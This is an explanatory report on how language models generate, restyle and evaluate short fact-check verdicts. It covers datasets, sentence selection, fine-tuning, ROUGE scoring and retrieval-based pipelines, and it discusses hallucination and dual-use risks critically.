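# Automated fact-check verdicts: how summarisation models write and restyle them, and how the same pipeline can produce misinformation

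## Claims, fact-checks and verdicts

A fact-check verdict explains in one to a few sentences why a claim is true or false. In this field, a claim is any statement that somebody checks, whether it turns out to be true, partly true or false. Professional fact-checkers write verdicts to go with their articles, for readers who want the answer before the evidence. Since about 2020, researchers have also trained language models (programs that generate text) to write verdicts, and since 2023 to rewrite them in the style of one person's reply to another on social media.

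Fact-checkers mostly pick claims that they suspect of being misinformation. *The Power of the Crowd* (Stöckel, Stöckli and colleagues, 2025) defines misinformation as false information that people may spread on purpose or by accident. Disinformation is the part that someone spreads on purpose. The same false sentence about a vaccine can therefore be disinformation when its inventor posts it and ordinary misinformation when someone who believes it passes it on. Software is unlikely to be able to identify intent from a sentence, so Russo (2026) uses "misinformation" for both in *Through Smoke and Mirrors of the Post-Truth Era*, a doctoral thesis on generating verdicts.

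"False" is also hard to define. Many researchers call a claim false when it contradicts expert consensus. Where no consensus exists, Stöckel and colleagues favour defining it by the best evidence available at the time, and they accept that the answer may change as evidence comes in. Russo calls the true/false distinction a necessary simplification. It lets researchers build and test systems, but a technically accurate claim can still mislead by leaving things out.

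### From claim to verdict

Most fact-checking organisations work in roughly the same way, according to Russo. Staff choose a claim based on how far it has spread and how much harm it could do. They gather evidence from research, official documents and experts, and often ask whoever made the claim what it is based on. They write up the evidence in a fact-check article, then give a verdict, which is a judgement on the claim, usually with a short statement of the reasons. Checking a single claim can take a professional several hours or even days, as Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos (2021) note in *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking*, and this is the main argument for automating some of the work.

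Computer scientists divide the process a little differently. Guo and colleagues distinguish claim detection, evidence retrieval and claim verification, and split verification into predicting a label (such as "false") and producing a justification for it. They use "verdict" for the label alone. Russo, like others who generate these texts, uses it for a short explanation that includes the judgement, which is the more useful sense when discussing what readers see.

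Producing a verdict in this fuller sense means deciding what the evidence shows and explaining that decision. If a model writes its verdict from a finished fact-check article, a person has already chosen the claim, found the evidence and decided what it shows, so the model only has to explain the decision. A model that has to search for its own evidence must also decide what it shows.

### Why an explanation, and why a short one

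Two checks by the British organisation Full Fact show how a verdict label can mislead readers who don't see the explanation. In September 2020 a Facebook post drew attention to the claim that if the British government rushed an unlicensed Covid-19 vaccine into use, its manufacturers would be exempt from civil liability. Full Fact judged this "generally correct" in *Unlicensed vaccine manufacturers are immune from some, but not all, civil liability* (2020). Early in 2021 it rated another Facebook post "partly false", in part because the post made the blunter claim that vaccine manufacturers have no liability. Both explanations say, in almost the same words, that manufacturers have immunity from some civil liability but not all of it. Someone who saw only the labels might conclude that the law, or Full Fact's position, had changed.

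The usual argument for explanations is that a bare denial leaves a gap in the reader's picture of events, which an explanation fills. Guo and colleagues and *Countering Misinformation via Emotional Response Generation* (Russo, Kaszefski-Yaschuk and colleagues, 2023) both rely on a 2012 article by the psychologist Stephan Lewandowsky and co-authors for this argument. Guo and colleagues also repeat a stronger warning, that simply calling a claim false can "backfire" and increase belief in it.

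The warning about backfire has not held up well. Stöckel and colleagues observe that corrections do not backfire most of the time. An experiment in *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?* tested for one possible form of backfire, in which a fact-check makes a false claim familiar to people who had never seen it and so leads them to believe it. People who read only the fact-check gave the false claims an average belief rating of 4.39, compared with 4.38 among people who had seen neither the claim nor the fact-check.

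Better evidence for explanations comes from Drolsbach, Solovev and Pröllochs (2024), in *Community notes increase trust in fact-checking on social media*. They showed 1,810 Americans 36 social-media posts, half of them misleading. Some participants saw the misleading posts with a bare warning flag attributed to either experts or other users. Others saw a community note, a short text written by X users to explain what was wrong with the post. On a scale from 0 to 1, trust averaged 0.63 for the notes, 0.59 for expert flags and 0.57 for user flags. Compared with no fact-check, the notes raised ratings of how misleading the posts were by 9.6 percentage points, and expert flags raised them by 7.1. Since user flags did slightly worse than expert flags, the extra trust probably came from the explanation and not from who wrote it. These gains are modest, though, and X users of differing views had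 already rated every note in the experiment as helpful, so an average explanation might do less well.

Not every kind of explanation seems to make a correction more effective. Two experiments in *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction* compared a simple "this is false" with a correction that also told readers whether the falsehood had begun as a lie or an honest mistake. Explaining the origin made no detectable difference. Readers presumably need an account of the facts in dispute, which a verdict is meant to supply.

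The fact-check article already contains such an account, but people on social media seldom open links, so a link to it would often go unread. In *Consumers and Curators*, Glenski, Pennycuff and Weninger (2017) logged all the activity of 309 Reddit users for a year and found that they voted on 73% of posts without first viewing the content. In the 35 million public Facebook posts analysed in *Sharing without clicking on news in social media* (2024), about 75% of forwarded links came from people who had not clicked on them.

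Unlike those two studies, *The small effects of short user corrections on misinformation* (Altay, Andı, Badrinathan and colleagues, 2025) tested links to fact-checks separately. Its 3,000 participants in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom saw false posts about Covid-19, some with a short correction from another user underneath. Adding a link to a news organisation's fact-check made no statistically significant difference to how much people believed the posts, even though a preview displayed the fact-check's title. Participants could not click through, so the experiment did not test the effect of reading the article. Altay and colleagues add that few people look for fact-checks, and that some large platforms have recently cut back on displaying them automatically.

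Length is another obstacle. According to research on reading habits cited by Russo, long articles put readers off. Russo also recommends that an explanation make only a few points, since too many arguments may weaken it. A text meant for social media should therefore be short and appear in the conversation itself.

Professional fact-checkers rarely join conversations on social media. Russo and colleagues cite earlier research showing that ordinary users do most of the debunking there by replying directly to misleading posts, which researchers call social correction. It costs platforms nothing and can reach people who distrust experts and the press but will listen to someone they know. However, ordinary users make mistakes, and a mistaken correction can also change what readers believe. Stöckel and colleagues found that comments casting doubt on true news made readers believe it less.

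### Language models and two kinds of summary

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. The program selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until it reaches a stopping point. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its pieces, each calculated from everything before it. To get a verdict, a researcher gives the model a claim and a fact-check article to continue from. The calculation has no separate measure of truth, so the model produces a true sentence when its training and the text it was given make one likely.

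Training happens in two steps. Pre-training on a very large body of text gives the model a general command of language. Fine-tuning then trains it further on examples of one task, here claims and articles paired with verdicts that professionals wrote. After enough examples, the model is likely to continue an article with text that resembles a professional's verdict.

Writing a verdict from an article is a form of summarisation. Extractive summarisation, one of two approaches, copies sentences from the source. Applied to Full Fact's 2021 article, it might pick "However, manufacturers are not immune from all liability." Using only Full Fact's own words is a safeguard, but the "However" would have nothing to contrast with, and a reader would not learn what immunity the manufacturers do have.

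Abstractive summarisation writes the summary in new words. Full Fact's human writers did this when they wrote, as their verdict, that manufacturers "are immune to some, but not all, civil liability". That sentence combines the substance of two paragraphs and appears nowhere in the body of the article. A model can write such a sentence too, but it can also write an equally fluent one that the article does not support. Researchers call this error hallucination, and they call a text faithful if its source supports everything in it. A faithful summary can still be false if the article is mistaken.

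### One verdict in three styles

Full Fact's liability claim also appears in VerMouth, a dataset of about 12,000 claim-verdict pairs that Russo and colleagues published in 2023. They used a language model to restyle Full Fact's dry originals, changing the tone but keeping the content, and human editors checked the output. Their paper gives the liability example in three versions. The neutral wording is Full Fact's own, and the longer texts are paraphrased here.

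| Style | Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | "The vaccine manufacturers do not have liability." | "Covid-19 vaccine manufacturers are immune to some, but not all, civil liability." |
| Social media | A "breaking" post, with hashtags, announces a recent court ruling under which nobody can hold vaccine makers responsible for problems with their products. | The reply grants that manufacturers have some protection, says that they still face civil liability for certain issues, and stresses that people should know this. |
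| Emotional | Someone who has lost a loved one to vaccine complications is furious that manufacturers have no liability and wants them held to account. | The reply begins with sympathy for the loss. It says that manufacturers have some immunity but that this is not absolute, mentions a government compensation programme for people with serious reactions, and ends with good wishes and hashtags. |

All three verdicts make the same central point, and the restyled ones sound far more like something a person would post. However, rewriting the claim introduced a court ruling that is not in Full Fact's article. The article attributes the immunity to a UK law on vaccines that the government rolls out before they have full marketing authorisation. Russo and colleagues tolerated invented details in claims because real misleading posts are full of them, but the reply does not challenge this one, so a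 reader could come away believing that a court had ruled on the matter.

Full Fact's article does not mention the compensation programme either. The editors' instructions allowed a verdict to include a new argument if it was factual or a matter of opinion, so the addition broke no rule, but someone had to check it against a source other than the fact-check.

Full Fact's own one-line verdict doesn't mention that the law in question is British, and neither do the other two verdicts. The article underneath makes this clear on Full Fact's website, but a reply on social media doesn't come with one.

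### Where the truth comes from

Researchers in computational journalism were discussing automated fact-checking by 2010 or 2011, as Guo and colleagues recount. In 2014 Andreas Vlachos and Sebastian Riedel proposed treating fact-checking as a sequence of language-processing tasks. Most early systems produced labels, and those that gave reasons highlighted words or printed chains of logical rules, which few lay readers could follow. Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Fact Checking Explanations*, presented the first study of generating the explanations automatically. They used extractive summarisation, and Neema Kotonya and Francesca Toni tried abstractive summarisation the same year. Restyling followed with VerMouth in 2023. Since then, large general-purpose models, which can follow written instructions without fine-tuning for each task, have spread to every stage of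 the process. Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Large Language Models in Automated Fact-Checking*, reviewed 199 papers on their use and report that researchers generally intend such systems to support human decisions, not to act as judges of truth. *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* (2026) describes a system that writes whole fact-check articles, the kind of document that the 2020 systems summarised.

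Machines have taken over more and more of the writing, and Russo acknowledges that the components of a verdict generator could also produce persuasive disinformation. This is called dual use, meaning that one tool serves both a beneficial and a harmful purpose. It raises the question of which part of the pipeline guarantees that its output is true.

Guo and colleagues explain that developers usually assume a source, such as an encyclopedia, is trustworthy and count a claim as true if it agrees with that source. For this reason they often prefer the labels "supported" and "refuted" to "true" and "false". Russo and colleagues openly assumed that Full Fact's verdicts were trustworthy because professionals had written them, and reasoned that a new verdict that differs only in style must be trustworthy too. This holds only if the fact-checkers were right and the rewriting didn't change the content,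 but the emotional reply about vaccine liability did change it slightly.

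## Turning a fact-check article into a short verdict

The first systems for generating verdicts either copied sentences from a fact-check article or wrote new ones. Russo, Tekiroğlu and Guerini (2023), in *Benchmarking the Generation of Fact Checking Explanations*, tested both approaches, separately and together, in 960 combinations of dataset, selection method, model, training and way of generating text. Results were best when a program first picked out the article's sentences closest to the claim and a summarisation model then rewrote them as a verdict.

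The models in that comparison are now outdated. They could read only 512 or 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words) at a time, and newer models can read far more. Some newer systems also work without professional examples, and *Generating Zero-shot Abstractive Explanations for Rumour Verification* (2024) describes one for rumours. The task has changed much less. Vykopal and colleagues still list summarising fact-check articles among the uses of generative models, and in later chapters of Russo's thesis, newer models receive a claim and an article in eight European languages. The older pipeline carries out each step separately, which makes it easier to see what goes into a verdict.

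### Two sets of professional verdicts

The rewriting model learns from triples of a claim, a fact-check article and the verdict a professional wrote. The larger of the two collections comes from PolitiFact, an American site that mainly checks statements by politicians. It began as LIAR-PLUS, a 2018 dataset of 12,836 claims with PolitiFact's justifications. Other researchers later used examples from LIAR-PLUS to generate deceptive explanations.

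LIAR-PLUS was not ideal for teaching a model to write verdicts. It was designed for training models to predict PolitiFact's ratings, so it leaves out any sentence that gives the rating away, such as "this statement is false". For some articles, it also uses the last five sentences as a makeshift verdict. Russo and colleagues judged these substitutes poor and discarded them, kept the sentences that state the rating, and named the resulting dataset LIAR++.

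The second dataset, FullFact, comes from Full Fact's website. About a third of its claims are about health, and many others are about the economy or Europe. VerMouth, the dataset of emotional and social-media verdicts, contains restyled versions of this material.

| | LIAR++ | FullFact |
|---|---|---|
| Source | PolitiFact | Full Fact |
| Triples | 6,451 | 1,838 |
| Period | 2007 to 2016 | 2010 to 2021 |
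| Average article | 818 words | 632 words |
| Average claim | 18 words | 15 words |
| Average verdict | 114 words in 6.3 sentences | 30 words in 1.9 sentences |

The two organisations' verdicts differ in form as well as length. PolitiFact usually starts by repeating the claim, then gives its reasons and ends with a rating. In one verdict, it quotes Hillary Clinton's statement that hate crimes against American Muslims had tripled after the attacks in Paris and San Bernardino. It then reports that an academic's figures show such a rise but not whether the rate stayed that high, and rates the statement "Mostly True".

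Full Fact's verdicts start with the explanation. In 2021 a free newspaper, *The Light*, claimed that Covid-19 vaccinations had caused 1,400 deaths and a million injuries in the UK. In its one-sentence verdict, Full Fact explained that people had reported these events "following the vaccine, not necessarily because of it".

### Choosing the sentences

Most of the articles were too long for the models. In LIAR++, 98% exceeded 512 tokens and 54% exceeded 1,024, compared with 66% and 24% in FullFact. The simplest remedy is to cut the article off at the limit, but this can remove important material because both organisations discuss the claim throughout the article. Russo and colleagues therefore expected choosing sentences from the whole article to work better.

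The program splits the article into sentences and uses the model Sentence-BERT to turn the claim and each sentence into a vector, which is a list of numbers. Reimers and Gurevych (2019) built Sentence-BERT from BERT, a language model that produces a vector for every token it reads. They averaged these vectors to get one for the whole sentence. Averaging alone gave poor results, so they trained the model further on about a million pairs of sentences, labelled by whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. After this training, sentences with similar meanings tend to have vectors that point in similar directions.

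Cosine similarity measures how close those directions are. If *c* is the vector for the claim and *s* is the vector for a sentence, the formula is:

$$\cos(c,s)=\frac{c\cdot s}{\lVert c\rVert\,\lVert s\rVert}=\frac{\sum_i c_i s_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i c_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i s_i^2}}$$

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. The bottom divides this by the lengths of the vectors, so only their directions affect the score. A score of 1 means the vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles. For example, (1, 2) and (2, 3) score 0.99, while (1, 2) and (2, −1) score 0. Real sentence vectors contain hundreds of numbers, but the calculation is the same.

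The program ranks the sentences by their scores and keeps as many of the best as fit in the model's input. Putting these sentences back in their original order usually gave better verdicts than leaving them in order of rank, probably because it kept the text coherent. Ranked order worked better for a few combinations of model and dataset.

A sentence can be very similar to a claim without being useful evidence about it. For the claim in *The Light*, the method selected two sentences. The first reports the newspaper's claim. The second says that by 7 July 2021 the British medicines regulator's reporting scheme had recorded just over 1,470 deaths following a Covid-19 vaccination. On their own, these sentences seem to confirm the claim. They leave out Full Fact's main point, that a death after a vaccination may have had another cause.

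The sentences most similar to the claim might only rephrase it, so Russo and colleagues tried choosing the least similar ones instead. That worked much worse on both datasets. Similarity is therefore a useful but imperfect guide to which parts of an article matter.

Results from Reimers and Gurevych suggest one reason for this. They tested Sentence-BERT on arguments about gun control, gay marriage and the death penalty, where two arguments counted as fully similar only if they made the same claim for the same reasons. The correlation between the model's scores and people's ratings was 0.74 when the training data covered all three topics, but fell to 0.51 on topics missing from the training data. It is evidently easier to recognise that two sentences share a subject than that they share a line of reasoning, and fact-checkers often deal with new subjects.

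### Rewriting them as a verdict

The selected sentences go to a model that can already summarise. Russo and colleagues tried two versions of PEGASUS, as well as the larger T5 and the smaller DistilBART. One of the PEGASUS versions did best on LIAR++, and its training shows how a model can learn to summarise from documents that have no summaries.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *PEGASUS*, wanted far more training examples than human summaries could provide. They made their own by removing whole sentences from ordinary documents:

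1. A program scores each sentence by how many words it shares with the rest of the document. Zhang and colleagues used this overlap as a rough measure of importance.
2. The program removes high-scoring sentences, leaving markers in the gaps, and joins them together as a substitute for a summary.
3. The model reads the remaining text and learns to write the missing sentences.

In trials with a smaller version of the model, removing the highest-scoring sentences worked better than removing random ones or the first few. The full model had 568 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Zhang and colleagues trained one copy on text from 350 million web pages and another on 1.5 billion news and news-like articles.

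PEGASUS then needed fine-tuning on real summaries. One version used for verdicts was trained on about 227,000 BBC articles with one-sentence summaries, and the other on about 311,000 CNN and *Daily Mail* articles with bullet-point summaries. Zhang and colleagues showed that PEGASUS could learn a new kind of summary from few examples. With only 1,000 examples from each of twelve summarisation datasets, it beat the best earlier results on six of them. This is useful for fact-checking because professional verdicts are scarce, and FullFact contains only 1,838 triples.

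A further round of fine-tuning teaches the model to produce the professional's verdict from the claim and the shortened article. The standard way to do this is to minimise the following quantity, called the loss:

$$L=-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(y_t\mid y_1,\ldots,y_{t-1},c,a)$$

Here *c* is the claim, *a* is the shortened article, *y*₁ to *y*ₜ are the tokens of the professional verdict up to position *t*, and *T* is the length of the whole verdict. The loss is small when the model gives a high probability to each token in that verdict.

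Full Fact concluded in one verdict that Covid-19 vaccine manufacturers are immune to "some, but not all, civil liability". When the model reaches the word "some", that word adds 0.69 to the loss if the model gives it a probability of 0.5, and 4.61 if the probability is 0.01. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the total loss, which makes "some" more likely the next time a similar claim and article appear.

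If the verdict in the training data had wrongly said that manufacturers were immune to all civil liability, the same calculation would have made "all" more likely. Fine-tuning rewards the model only for producing text that resembles the training verdicts, and the formula includes no test of whether those verdicts are true or even supported by their articles.

Russo and colleagues fine-tuned each model on just one graphics processor, going through the training data five times. They got the best verdicts with beam search, which keeps several promising partial texts (five, in this case) as it writes and then chooses the one with the highest overall probability.

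For the claim in *The Light*, the fine-tuned model wrote that the statement was "technically correct" but that a death reported after a vaccination does not prove that the vaccine caused it. This is much better than the two copied sentences because it explains what is wrong with the inference. However, the claim said that the deaths and injuries were *from* vaccinations, so "technically correct" concedes too much, a concession that Full Fact's own verdict does not make.

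### Measuring resemblance

With hundreds of combinations to compare, the researchers needed an automatic score. They used ROUGE, which counts the words or phrases that a generated text shares with a reference text, in this case the professional verdict. A sequence of *n* consecutive words is an *n*-gram. For each *n*-gram *g*, ROUGE counts how often it appears in the generated text *G* and in the reference *R*, and takes the smaller number. Adding these up gives the number of matches:

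$$m_n=\sum_g \min\big(\text{count}_G(g),\,\text{count}_R(g)\big)$$

Recall is the number of matches divided by the number of *n*-grams in the reference, and precision is the number of matches divided by the number in the generated text. The usual score, F1, combines them:

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

ROUGE-1 counts single words and ROUGE-2 counts pairs. ROUGE-L measures the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts, even if other words come between them.

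A false verdict can get a high ROUGE-1 score. Full Fact's verdict on vaccine liability reads "Covid-19 vaccine manufacturers are immune to some, but not all, civil liability", which is 12 words if "Covid-19" counts as one. If a model left out "some, but not", it would produce the false verdict that manufacturers "are immune to all civil liability". All nine words of that verdict appear in Full Fact's, so precision is 1. Recall is 9/12, or 0.75, and the ROUGE-1 score is 0.86, while every system in the benchmark averaged below 0.5.

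ROUGE has the same limitation as the training loss, since both compare a text with what a professional wrote. It has other faults, but it can still show whether one method's verdicts are closer to professional ones than another's.

### Copying against rewriting

Before 2023, the evidence on whether to copy or rewrite was mixed. Atanasova and colleagues trained a small language model to choose four sentences from each PolitiFact article in LIAR-PLUS. A program created the training labels by looking for the four sentences that together shared the most word pairs with PolitiFact's justification. The model scored 0.357 on ROUGE-1, compared with 0.281 for taking the first four sentences. But the labelling program, which had access to the justification, scored only 0.436, so even a very good choice of sentences would not look much like what PolitiFact's writers produced.

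Kazemi, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Extractive and Abstractive Explanations for Fact-Checking and Evaluation of News*, found that copying sentences worked better than generating new text on the LIAR-PLUS dataset. Their extractive method, which ranked sentences by their similarity to one another and to the claim, scored 0.309 for closeness to human explanations. They also fine-tuned GPT-2, an early general-purpose language model, to write explanations, and it scored 0.240. On a second dataset, of reviews of health journalism, GPT-2 came slightly closer to the human explanations than the extractive method did.

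One of their examples shows how badly rewriting could fail. A politician had said that nearly half of Oregon's children were poor. PolitiFact's article explained that about a quarter were poor by the federal definition and roughly another fifth lived in low-income families. The copied sentences included this correction, but GPT-2 wrote that about 47% of the state's children were *not* poor, then that the share who were poor was "not half yet", and finally that it was "closer to half".

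Kotonya and Toni (2020), in *Explainable Automated Fact-Checking for Public Health Claims*, had already combined the two approaches. They collected 11,800 health claims with explanations by journalists, used Sentence-BERT to rank the sentences of each article, and passed the ranked sentences to a model that wrote a summary. Training on health material improved the results. However, the part of their model that wrote the text started with random parameters, whereas all of PEGASUS was pre-trained. In preliminary tests on LIAR++ and FullFact, Russo and colleagues found that Kotonya and Toni's type of model did worse than the ones they chose.

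The full benchmark shows more clearly when rewriting helps. The table gives Russo and colleagues' ROUGE-1 scores for copied sentences and for PEGASUS fine-tuned on CNN and *Daily Mail* summaries. In every PEGASUS row, the model received the sentences most similar to the claim.

| Method | LIAR++ | FullFact |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the first sentences | 0.347 | 0.258 |
| Copy the sentences most central to the article | 0.373 | 0.267 |
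| Copy the sentences most similar to the claim | 0.393 | 0.300 |
| PEGASUS, no training on verdicts | 0.267 | 0.281 |
| PEGASUS, fine-tuned on verdicts, article only | 0.463 | 0.319 |
| PEGASUS, fine-tuned on verdicts, claim and article | 0.476 | 0.355 |

Without training on verdicts, all four models produced rewrites that were worse than the copied sentences on LIAR++, and on FullFact only T5 did slightly better than copying. After fine-tuning, every model beat copying on both datasets. An organisation with no verdicts to train on would therefore have done better to copy sentences, while one with a couple of thousand could have used the combined pipeline.

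Some of the improvement on LIAR++ probably comes from the format of PolitiFact's verdicts. They nearly always repeat the claim and end with a rating, so a model can score higher by learning this formula without explaining anything better. Full Fact's verdicts have no such formula and are much shorter, which may be why fine-tuning improved the scores less there.

Giving the model the claim as well as the article helped in every case, even though the program had already used the claim to choose the sentences and the articles usually quote it. For PEGASUS, the gain was 0.013 on LIAR++ and 0.036 on FullFact. The improvement is unlikely to come from the model repeating the claim, since the gain was larger on FullFact, where verdicts rarely repeat it. More likely, the claim helps the model identify which point the verdict should address, since an article often discusses several related ones.

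How much text a model could read mattered less. On average, models with a 1,024-token limit did better on LIAR++ (0.468 against 0.450), and those with a 512-token limit did slightly better on FullFact (0.360 against 0.353). Russo and colleagues attribute this to the length of the articles, and found that the 512-token models did better on short articles from both datasets. But each group contained only two models, which also differed in size and earlier training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the limit.

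### Training on one organisation and testing on the other

A model that has learned to explain evidence should be able to do so for articles from a different fact-checker. To check this, Russo and colleagues fine-tuned models on PolitiFact's verdicts and tested them on Full Fact's articles, then did the reverse. Scores fell sharply. PEGASUS dropped from 0.355 to 0.286 on FullFact and from 0.476 to 0.244 on LIAR++. The LIAR++ score was lower than the 0.267 it achieved without any training on verdicts.

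Russo and colleagues attribute the fall to differences in style and say that the quality of the verdicts did not decline. The way ROUGE is calculated partly supports this. If a model trained on Full Fact writes a 30-word verdict and PolitiFact's has 114 words, the ROUGE-1 score cannot exceed 0.42, even if all 30 words match. The same limit applies when a 114-word verdict is compared with a 30-word reference. But the benchmark did not include a human evaluation, so quality may have fallen too.

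In the examples, models reproduce the form of the verdicts they were trained on. One Full Fact article checked a claim that university applications had fallen by 4%. Full Fact's verdict was that the number of applicants to UK institutions had fallen by 4% from the previous year. The model trained on PolitiFact wrote a longer answer that gave figures and reasons for the fall and ended with "We rate this claim True."

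In the other direction, the model trained on Full Fact summarised a PolitiFact check of a claim that Muslim nations did not "call out" people who celebrated the attacks of 11 September 2001. PolitiFact had found no official condemnation of the celebrations, but noted that Muslim governments and religious leaders had condemned the attacks themselves. It rated the claim "Half True" for leaving out this important information. The model's three-sentence summary gave much the same facts but no rating, so readers would have to work out for themselves how misleading the claim was.

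Training one model on both datasets solved most of the problem. PEGASUS then scored 0.473 on LIAR++ and 0.367 on FullFact, about as well as separate models trained on each. It presumably used cues in the articles to produce the right kind of verdict. Developers can therefore train one model on the verdicts of several organisations and use it for all of them.

Style and judgement are hard to separate in these verdicts. PolitiFact's writers end with a rating based on the evidence, but a model trained on their verdicts also learns the rating as a standard ending. Russo and colleagues report that their models occasionally wrote "we rate this statement as false" about true statements, which they attribute to how often that sentence appears in LIAR++. The training loss penalises a wrong rating, but it gives the word "false" no more weight than any other word in a verdict that averages 114 words.

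One possible remedy is to train the model to predict the rating as a separate task. In 2020, Atanasova and colleagues trained a model to choose explanatory sentences and predict PolitiFact's rating at the same time. It scored 0.323 out of 1 on a measure of accuracy averaged over the six ratings, compared with 0.313 for a model trained only to predict ratings. Its explanations had a slightly lower ROUGE score than those of a model trained only to choose sentences, but human judges tended to prefer them.

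Newer models may well predict ratings more accurately, but this second task still rewards agreement with PolitiFact. If PolitiFact has rated a claim wrongly, the model will learn the wrong rating.

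## Writing a verdict when no fact-check exists

Summarising a fact-check article works only if somebody has already checked the claim and somebody else has matched it to the right article. On social media nobody does the matching, and a new claim has no article. The usual remedy is retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program searches a collection of documents and a language model writes the verdict from the best matches. The writing step changes little, but the verdict now depends on whether the search finds the right documents and whether those documents settle the claim.

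Russo, Menini and colleagues (2025), in *Face the Facts! Evaluating RAG-based Pipelines for Professional Fact-Checking*, tested this with two collections. The first contained Full Fact's own articles, so the program only had to find the right one. The second replaced those articles with the web pages they linked to, excluding social networks and the original sources of the claims. About 20 professional fact-checkers had told the researchers that they consult trusted sources and do not rely on searching the open web.

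Searching the second collection is still easier than finding evidence on a new claim, because the collection contains only pages that Full Fact's staff had already found and thought worth linking to.

### Searching with an emotional claim

Each claim came in Full Fact's neutral wording, in a social-media style and in up to six emotional versions from the VerMouth dataset. One angry post says that 53 people in Gibraltar died within ten days of receiving Pfizer's Covid-19 vaccine. The rest of the post is of little use in a search. The writer is "absolutely furious", asks how anyone can trust these vaccines and adds two hashtags.

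Russo and colleagues compared four kinds of search:

- Keyword search, which researchers call sparse, scores a document by how many of the claim's words it contains and gives rare words more weight.
- Dense search compares vectors, much as Sentence-BERT does when it picks sentences from an article.
- Hybrid search runs both, then uses another model to rank the results again.
- Model-based search also compares vectors, but they come from a language model with 7 billion parameters, which is told to look for documents that support or refute the claim.

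The table gives the percentage of claims for which the right Full Fact article came first.

| Wording of the claim | Keyword | Dense | Hybrid | Model-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 90.3 | 90.5 | 96.6 | 96.0 |
| Social media | 77.0 | 79.9 | 93.7 | 93.7 |
| Emotional | 77.8 | 83.9 | 90.5 | 93.8 |
| Social media, main fact only | 77.8 | 80.1 | 93.7 | 91.4 |
| Emotional, main fact only | 83.5 | 84.6 | 90.5 | 93.2 |

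Emotional wording reduced the performance of keyword search by 12.5 percentage points but that of model-based search by only 2.2. Keyword search treats "furious" as one more word to match, while the vectors used in model-based search depend more on the meaning of the whole post.

For the last two rows, a language model, Llama 2, first reduced each post to its main fact. It turned the Gibraltar post into one plain sentence about the 53 deaths. An evaluator checked 70 of these extractions and found three failures, all on posts that presented their point as an opinion. Extraction recovered almost half of what keyword search had lost on emotional claims, but very little on social-media ones. It made no difference to hybrid search and made model-based search slightly worse, perhaps because it sometimes removed a useful detail.

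Russo and colleagues also split the articles into passages of up to 100 tokens and retrieved ten at a time. With the original wordings, model-based search always included at least one passage from the right article, but it was less good at ranking all the relevant passages near the top. Its mean average precision, which measures this ranking and is 1 when perfect, was 0.66 for neutral claims and 0.60 for emotional ones. Keyword search scored 0.39 and 0.27, so a model writing from its results would have had to ignore far more irrelevant text.

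Removing the fact-checks hurt retrieval much more than emotional wording did. In the second collection, model-based search put at least one relevant passage in its top ten for only 68.3% of neutral claims, compared with 100% in the first. For emotional claims the figure was 63.7%, and extracting the main fact now helped, raising it to 67.1%. In hybrid search, extraction raised the figure by about two points for emotional claims but lowered it by five for social-media claims.

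Even the best result, 68.9%, means the search found nothing from Full Fact's sources for almost a third of the claims. The search also counts as successful if it finds a single passage from a relevant page, and that passage may not contain the fact needed to judge the claim.

### Writing from what the search finds

The retrieved text then went to a language model with instructions to reply to the claim in no more than three sentences, match its style, and use only the text supplied. If that text was insufficient, the model was to reply that it didn't know. Russo and colleagues tried five models with instructions alone (zero-shot) and with one worked example added (one-shot). They also fine-tuned the best model, the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, on about 200 examples for each style of claim.

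The fine-tuning examples included irrelevant passages, because a real search returns them too. In one example, the claim is that the presidents of Haiti, Tanzania and Zambia died because they had refused Covid-19 vaccines. The supplied text includes two passages about cocaine use in England and Wales, which the model has to learn to ignore.

Verdicts written from the second collection had weaker support in the retrieved text. On SummaC, an automatic measure of how consistent a text is with its source, the untuned Llama 2 model averaged 0.35 with passages from fact-checks and 0.28 with passages from other sources. Fine-tuning raised these scores slightly, to 0.38 and 0.30. Russo and colleagues point out that a fact-check gathers everything about one claim in one place, while in the second collection it was spread over about four pages per claim. They read the verdicts and still found most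 of them informative and faithful to the passages.

They then asked three language technology experts to compare verdicts in pairs, using 72 claims and only the fact-check collection. The evaluators mostly found the untuned model's verdicts more informative. For emotional fit, they preferred the fine-tuned model's verdicts and the reference verdicts from the two datasets. They tended to choose the untuned model's verdicts as better overall, though its lead was smaller for more emotional claims.

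An example suggests why. The claim was that nearly half of people who catch Covid-19 develop depression afterwards. The fine-tuned model wrote in two sentences that a study had found symptoms of depression in 48% of people who had had Covid-19, but that the symptoms might have begun before the pandemic. The untuned model wrote five sentences, though the limit was three, and added that the study had no comparison group. It also wrote that the study suggested depressed people were more likely to have long-term symptoms, which none of the ten retrieved passages supports.

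Evaluators judged informativeness by choosing which verdict contained "more information supporting its stance". That favours longer verdicts, and an invented finding counts as information unless the evaluator checks it. None of the three questions was about whether a verdict was true. Russo and colleagues offer another reason why the fine-tuned model did poorly: it learned from Full Fact's verdicts, which were meant to sit above a full article.

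### Evidence in another language

A search may also turn up evidence in a different language from the claim. Russo, Sadeghi and colleagues (2025), in *EuroVerdict*, tested how much this matters, using 1,642 claims in German, Greek, English, Spanish, French, Italian, Polish and Romanian. Two professional fact-checkers for each language chose claims that existing fact-checks had rated false, partly false or lacking context. They wrote a new verdict for each claim. The verdicts averaged 35 words and had to make sense to someone who hadn't seen any image or video involved.

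The fact-checkers also supplied links to other evidence, but the experiments did not use them. The model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, still received a finished fact-check article, either in its original language or machine-translated into English. EuroVerdict therefore tests how well a model writes verdicts across languages, not how well it finds evidence.

Russo and colleagues compared fine-tuning with plain instructions and with chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model answers questions about the claim and the evidence before writing the verdict. The table gives ROUGE-1 scores against the professional verdicts, with the instructions in English.

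| Method | Original article | Translated article |
|---|---|---|
| Plain instructions | 0.325 | 0.302 |
| Chain of thought | 0.270 | 0.258 |
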